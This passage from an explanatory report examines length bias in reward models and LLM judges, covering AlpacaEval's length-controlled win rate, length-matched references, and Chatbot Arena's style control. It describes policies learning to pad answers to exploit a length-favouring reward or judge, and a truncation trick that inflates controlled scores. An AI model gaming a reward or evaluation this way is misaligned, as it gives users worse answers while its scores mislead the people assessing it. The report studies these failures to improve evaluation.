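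The policy's longer answers probably don't explain its lower IFBench score. Weng and colleagues also trained three versions of this policy with different length controls. All three wrote answers about 30% shorter, but scored slightly lower still on IFBench, between 37 and 39. Length remains an unlikely explanation whether the visible answers grew by more or less than 10%, which is uncertain because the measured lengths include the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

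Optimizing for a reward doesn't always harm abilities the reward doesn't target. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, again with this Skywork model. The trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stayed at the starting level of 0.56 and fell to 0.41 only when they added a strong length penalty. Its answers averaged about 200 tokens, far from the range in which Li and colleagues saw a score drop.

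*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a production reasoning model, describes the same problem. The developers varied the answer lengths in the reward model's training data, added adversarial examples and tested the reward model before using it, but these steps "frequently failed to prevent length bias during RL training." They therefore monitored the policy during training for answers that got longer without improving task performance. The report shows that length bias can go undetected in tests on fixed answers, but it gives no figures, so the size of the bias is unknown.

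No experiment so far has both a known range of rated lengths and a drop in quality that begins outside that range. Park and colleagues come closest to meeting the first condition, but they saw a judge's win rate level off, not fall. Where quality did drop, there were other changes too, such as a missing KL penalty or a strongly optimized policy whose decline remained after a length correction. An extremal failure of length is plausible, and the worked model shows how it would arise, but nobody has isolated one.

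The length-only reward of Singhal and colleagues has an adjustable target length $L$. Researchers could train policies with the same KL penalty and different targets, some within the range of lengths that raters had compared and some far beyond it, and have people judge the answers. If quality rose with the target up to the edge of that range and then fell, while the policies stayed roughly the same distance from the starting policy, length would be the natural explanation.

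## What length-controlled evaluation removes

Most of the win rates in the optimization experiments came from LLM judges or simulated annotators, and a judge that favours long answers will credit a policy for padding. Length-controlled evaluation tries to remove that credit after the judge has voted. The best-known version is the length-controlled win rate, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) added to the AlpacaEval benchmark.

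AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's developers knew that the judge favoured long answers but at first did not correct for this, because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. They decided to correct for it after AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard and they saw that models could exploit the judge's biases, probably much more than they could have exploited people's.

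### A regression with a removable term

Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody has those answers, so they estimate the result with a logistic regression fitted to the judge's existing verdicts:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

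Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two models' answers to instruction $x$, and $\mathrm{logistic}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the same function that turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. The model term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, which may, for example, be much stronger at coding than at other tasks. The factor $\psi_m - \psi_b$ sets how much that difficulty affects this pair of models.

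The length term divides the difference in length by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of such differences, then applies tanh, so extra length counts for less and less. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and five become almost exactly 1. However long an answer gets, the length term cannot exceed the coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction using all the models on the leaderboard. They then hold those difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model does not change the scores of the old ones. Finally, they remove the length term by setting the length difference to zero, then average the resulting predictions over the 805 instructions.

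Suppose the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1 and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted raw win rate is $\mathrm{logistic}(-0.4 + 0.76)$, or 58.9%. Without the length term it is $\mathrm{logistic}(-0.4)$, or 40.1%. The regression therefore predicts that the tested model beats the baseline with its longer answer but would lose at equal length.

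The length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 40% into 60%. The fitted coefficients also predict how any two models on the leaderboard would score against each other, even if the judge never compared them.

### What the correction does to scores

Dubois and colleagues wanted a score that a developer could not change much by asking a model to write more or less. They ran several models with three prompts: the standard one, one asking for as much detail as possible, and one asking for as concise an answer as possible that still gave all the necessary information.

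| | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrinks from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappears. The correction works less well for Claude 2.1, whose range falls from 15 points to 12. That range is smaller relative to its controlled scores, which are higher, but asking for more detail still clearly raises its score. Across all the models tested, the spread of scores relative to their average falls from 25% to 10%.

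A narrower range is an improvement only to the extent that the prompts changed padding but not content, and they probably changed both. GPT-4's detailed answers did far better than its concise ones with human raters in Hu and colleagues' study, so some of the 31 points removed from GPT-4 Turbo's range may have reflected a real difference in usefulness.

Agreement with people is a more direct test. Dubois and colleagues compared model rankings on AlpacaEval with those on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. Length control raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data to estimate how easily chance could produce the difference, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The raw correlation was already high, which left little room for improvement.

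Arena's voters may favour length too, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge by calling the site a "silver standard". LMSYS, which ran the site, found in *Does style matter?* (2024) that length affected votes more than any formatting feature it measured. If voters and the judge had favoured length equally, removing length from the judge's score should have reduced their agreement. The rise in agreement therefore suggests that the judge favoured length more than the voters did, although the rise could be due to chance.

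The largest changes on the leaderboard also fit this pattern. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open Mistral model trained by direct preference optimization, with answers selected by best-of-16, lost 8 places as its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues note that most of the models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, as we would expect if their developers had exploited the judge's preference for length, intentionally or not.

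### Truncated answers and rival corrections

The regression creates a new way to cheat. A developer can keep only the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about the same length, and cut the rest to a few characters. The truncated answers lose, but the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

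They reduced the problem by adding a weak penalty on large length coefficients during fitting, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. The truncated answers then scored 12.2%, still 8.5 points above their raw win rate. Truncating would not have helped in this case, because every GPT-4 version whose score they printed got at least 30% under length control with its answers intact. But the example shows that the controlled score is also a proxy, which a developer can raise while making the answers much worse.

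Two simpler corrections had already circulated among AlpacaEval's users. The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions by whether the tested model wrote more or less than the baseline, computes a win rate for each group and averages the two. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. In the table, sensitivity to prompting is the spread in scores across the concise, standard and verbose prompts, relative to the average score. Truncation gain is the number of points the truncated answers gain over their raw win rate.

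| | Truncation gain | Sensitivity to prompting | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Truncating most answers defeats the length-balanced win rate because the few good answers left at full length can make up almost all of one of its two length groups, and each group counts for half of the score regardless of its size. Normalizing resists truncation best because it uses only the average length and the average win rate, but its result is no longer a win rate. A score of 40% has no simple meaning, and a model can score something other than 50% against itself if the normalizing function is not chosen carefully.

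None of these differences in correlation is large, and Dubois and colleagues tested all four methods on a single benchmark with fairly simple English instructions and one prompt for the judge. They also acknowledge that their method assumes developers want to compare models as if their answers had equal length.

### Matching lengths instead of adjusting for them

Hu and colleagues argue that once length has influenced a verdict, no later adjustment can reliably remove its effect. They propose comparing answers of similar length from the start. For each AlpacaEval instruction, they had GPT-4 write five reference answers, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with the reference from its own length range.

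They tested the idea with the raters who had judged GPT-4's concise and detailed answers, and added a third prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. Each number is a win rate in per cent.

| GPT-4's prompt | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
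| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues find that length-controlled results differ from human ratings by 24, 7 and 17 points. With matched references, the judge and the human raters differ by about 1 point. They conclude that length control is inherently flawed.

That comparison is unfair because length control estimates the win rate at equal length, while the raters in the first column judged answers of unequal length. The human votes against matched references are closer to what Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate. The length-controlled win rate differs from those votes by 6, 2 and 10 points, which is better but still far worse than running the matched comparison.

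But length control fails by either standard on concise answers from other models. It gave Llama3-70B's concise answers a win rate of 25.7%, but people preferred them to matched references only 7.2% of the time. For Qwen1.5-72B the figures were 31.0% and 8.6%. A concise model's answers are shorter than the baseline's on almost every instruction, so the data contains few pairs of similar length. The regression has to extrapolate, and here it seems to have attributed to brevity some losses that weak content would have caused anyway.

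Results for the longest answers are also hard to interpret. Across the five length ranges of GPT-4's answers, the length-controlled win rate rose only gradually, from 43.8% in the shortest range to 54.3% in the second longest. In the longest range it fell by 18 points, although the raw win rate barely fell. The judge may have found those answers worse, or the regression may have extrapolated badly again, because the answers were about two and a half times as long as the baseline's.

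Length matching also shows roughly how much of a training gain depends on length. Hu and colleagues evaluated TÜLU 2, a family of open language models, before and after direct preference optimization, which lengthened the answers from about 190 words to about 275. The raw win rates of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against references of similar length, they rose by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained.

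Matching within a 200-word range can still pair a 60-word answer with a 150-word reference, which could be why GPT-4's concise answers lost about 70% of the time to references that GPT-4 also wrote. Matching can also hide that an answer is too long. The judge and the raters had disagreed about the offensive tweet, but they agreed once the reference was also more than 500 words long. Hu and colleagues present this as better alignment with people, but the short answer that people had wanted was no longer an option.

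*Following Length Constraints in Instructions (2024)* argues that most prompts leave the desired length open. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the reader is on a phone or preparing a report. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, therefore added a maximum length to 802 AlpacaEval instructions. They set each limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models and used that answer as the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically, so a model cannot win by writing more than its opponent.

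This changed the models' ranking. GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of comparisons overall. Llama3-70B-Instruct exceeded it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%, although the two models met the limit on different questions. GPT-4 Turbo probably wrote better answers when it stayed within the limit. The test penalises excess length, unlike regression or matching, but the researchers chose the limits without asking users how long an answer they wanted.

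### Controlling for length in human votes

The same regression works on people's votes. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model in which each model has one strength coefficient. In August 2024, LMSYS introduced "style control", which adds terms for four features: the length of the answers and the number of headers, lists and bold phrases in them. The length feature is

$$\frac{\mathrm{len}_A - \mathrm{len}_B}{\mathrm{len}_A + \mathrm{len}_B}$$

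before a final normalization. Dividing by the total makes a 20-token difference count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. AlpacaEval's length term, by contrast, would treat both differences alike. Arena also fits one length coefficient for all models, where AlpacaEval fits one for each.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the votes against an equally strong rival. Under style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, so plain formatting accounted for much of its disadvantage.

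When LMSYS controlled only for formatting and left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the regression attributed the effect of length to lists. Similarly, a regression that includes length will attribute to it the effects of any omitted factor that accompanies it, including useful content. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer to a hard question both longer and better. It calls its analysis observational and says it hopes to run randomized trials.

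In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added controls for emojis and tone. Length was still the largest single influence, with a coefficient of 0.238, but very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time. As with length, some of the effect of tone may reflect quality, since a dismissive answer may also be unhelpful.

The effect of length varies by setting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site found in August 2025 that style affected votes on web search answers differently, and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default there while it studied the difference. In May 2026 it added terms for two other biases in a new kind of vote, one towards the answer on the left of the screen and the other towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.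 Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched a rival ranking in 2025 that controls for answer length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

The last official AlpacaEval leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu. Researchers still run the benchmark, as Li and colleagues did in 2026, but not always with length control. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope, for example, reports the raw win rate and does not support the length-controlled one, according to its *alpaca_eval* documentation. Anyone comparing AlpacaEval scores from different papers therefore has to check which win rate each paper reports.

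### Length control in the worked model

The worked model of informativeness $I$, verbosity $V$ and length $L = I + V$ lets us compare a controlled score with true quality. Suppose an LLM judge gives each answer a score of $I + 0.5V$, which credits information correctly but also rewards verbosity, which adds nothing to quality. Each language model under test has its own average informativeness and verbosity. Its answers vary around those averages from prompt to prompt, with $I$ and $V$ independent and each with variance 1.

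A regression can use only the length and the score. Using a straight line in place of the logistic curve and the tanh, the fitted slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(I + 0.5V,\; I + V)}{\mathrm{Var}(I + V)} = \frac{1 + 0.5}{2} = 0.75$$

The judge's score rises by 1 point for each extra unit of length that comes from information and by 0.5 for each that comes from verbosity. Information and verbosity vary equally, so the slope of score on length is the average of the two, 0.75. The controlled score is the language model's average raw score minus 0.75 times its average length. Scores and lengths are relative to a baseline with $I = 0$ and $V = 0$, and the last column gives the true quality of an answer with the averages shown.

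| Language model's average answer | Length | Raw score | Controlled score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative: $I = 1$, $V = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Padded: $I = 0$, $V = 2$ | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Heavily padded: $I = 0$, $V = 5$ | 5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | −4 |
| Informative but overlong: $I = 5$, $V = 0$ | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Terse: $I = 0$, $V = -2$ | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The informative and padded models both have a raw score of 1, although only the informative one is better than the baseline. Length control ranks the informative model above the padded one. The heavily padded model, which had the highest raw score of the three, falls well below both.

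The informative model pays for this too. Its raw score of 1 was exactly right, and control cuts it to 0.25. Some algebra shows why:

$$(I + 0.5V) - 0.75\,(I + V) = 0.25\,(I - V)$$

After length control, a unit of information adds 0.25 points to the score instead of 1, and a unit of verbosity subtracts 0.25 points instead of adding 0.5. The judge's error was to add 0.5 points per unit of verbosity. Subtracting $0.5V$ from each score would have corrected this exactly, but nobody observes $V$ separately. Length control subtracts 0.75 points per unit of length, whether it came from padding or elaboration.

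Length control can also overrate short answers. The terse model has no more information than the baseline and the same true quality, yet its controlled score is 0.5, twice that of the informative model. Real language models that write tersely usually also leave out information, which would lower their scores. In the experiment of Dubois and colleagues, asking for concise answers lowered GPT-4 Turbo's controlled score by 8 points and left Mixtral's almost unchanged. But length control seems to have overrated the concise answers of Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B in the same way as the terse model's.

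The problem would remain even if the judge had no bias. If the judge scored answers by $I$ alone, the slope would still be 1/2, because long natural answers are more informative on average. Length control would then wrongly subtract half a point from the informative model's score. A positive slope in the regression can therefore come from a biased judge or from an unbiased one that rewards the extra information longer answers tend to contain.

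Dubois and colleagues describe length as a path by which the choice of language model influences the judge, separate from the path through quality, and they try to block it. In the worked model, however, informativeness also makes answers longer. Holding length fixed means asking how good the informative model's answers would be if they were no longer than the baseline's. An answer that fits more information into the same length must be less verbose, so the controlled score measures something closer to density (information relative to padding) than to quality.

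The size of the deduction also depends on how each language model's answers vary, because AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for every model. If the padded model had the same average verbosity but a variance of 4 instead of 1, because it padded some answers much more than others, its coefficient would be 0.6 and its controlled score −0.2 instead of −0.5.

### Which Goodhart failures remain

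Length control works best against causal Goodhart, and only in the evaluation. A developer who pads answers can no longer expect a higher score for it, as Dubois and colleagues found when they prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be verbose. Claude 2.1 still gained from the verbose prompt, though part of that gain may have come from better content. Length control also does not identify padding. It takes a slope estimated from natural variation between answers and applies it to a difference in length that training or prompting may have produced in another way.

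Length control reduces regressional Goodhart only where the judge's errors involve length, and leaves its other errors in place. Tatsu Lab's AlpacaEval documentation warns that automatic evaluators may favour style over factual accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A length term could remove some of the penalty for brevity, but it would not make an evaluator notice the factual errors.

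Length control can make the remaining errors matter more. Suppose a third language model has average informativeness and verbosity of zero, but the judge likes its cheerful tone and adds 0.5 to every answer. Its raw score of 0.5 is below the informative model's 1. After control, it still scores 0.5 because its length equals the baseline's, while the informative model drops to 0.25 because control has removed some of its credit for information. This effect cannot have been very strong among the real models on AlpacaEval, where control moved the rankings closer to people's, though people also like a cheerful tone.

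Adding terms to the regression can remove more of these errors, and Arena's developers have added them for formatting, tone and position. If a new feature also correlates with quality, controlling for it raises the same difficulty as controlling for length. And a term can only remove errors that someone has already thought of and measured.

Length control removes almost none of the extremal Goodhart effect. The heavily padded model has a controlled score of −1.25 but a true quality of −4, because the judge in this example does not account for how tiresome an answer five units long is to read. The informative but overlong model shows the problem more clearly, since it has five times the controlled score of the ordinary informative model but the same true quality.

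Even if a better judge marked answers down for being too long, length control would remove the penalty. Suppose the length coefficient is −1, the model term is 0.4, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The raw win rate is 41.1%, and setting the length difference to zero raises it to 59.9%. Length control estimates how the model would do with answers as long as the baseline's, but people have to read the answers it actually writes. A test for extremal failure needs human judgements of those answers at their full length, or an explicit limit like the one in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*.

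Developers also compute the controlled score after training, so it does not change the reward. If a reward model favours padding, the policy will learn to pad, and the controlled win rate can only measure the result. Developers can use it to choose between finished policies, or to notice that a policy's gains came mostly from length. Getting shorter answers requires a change to the training itself, such as the per-token penalty that Park and colleagues tested. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a regression like theirs could also correct rewards during training. The policy would then optimize the controlled score directly. In the worked model, it would still gain by adding information, at a quarter of the old rate, and it would gain just as much by cutting words, whether or not anyone had found the answer too long.
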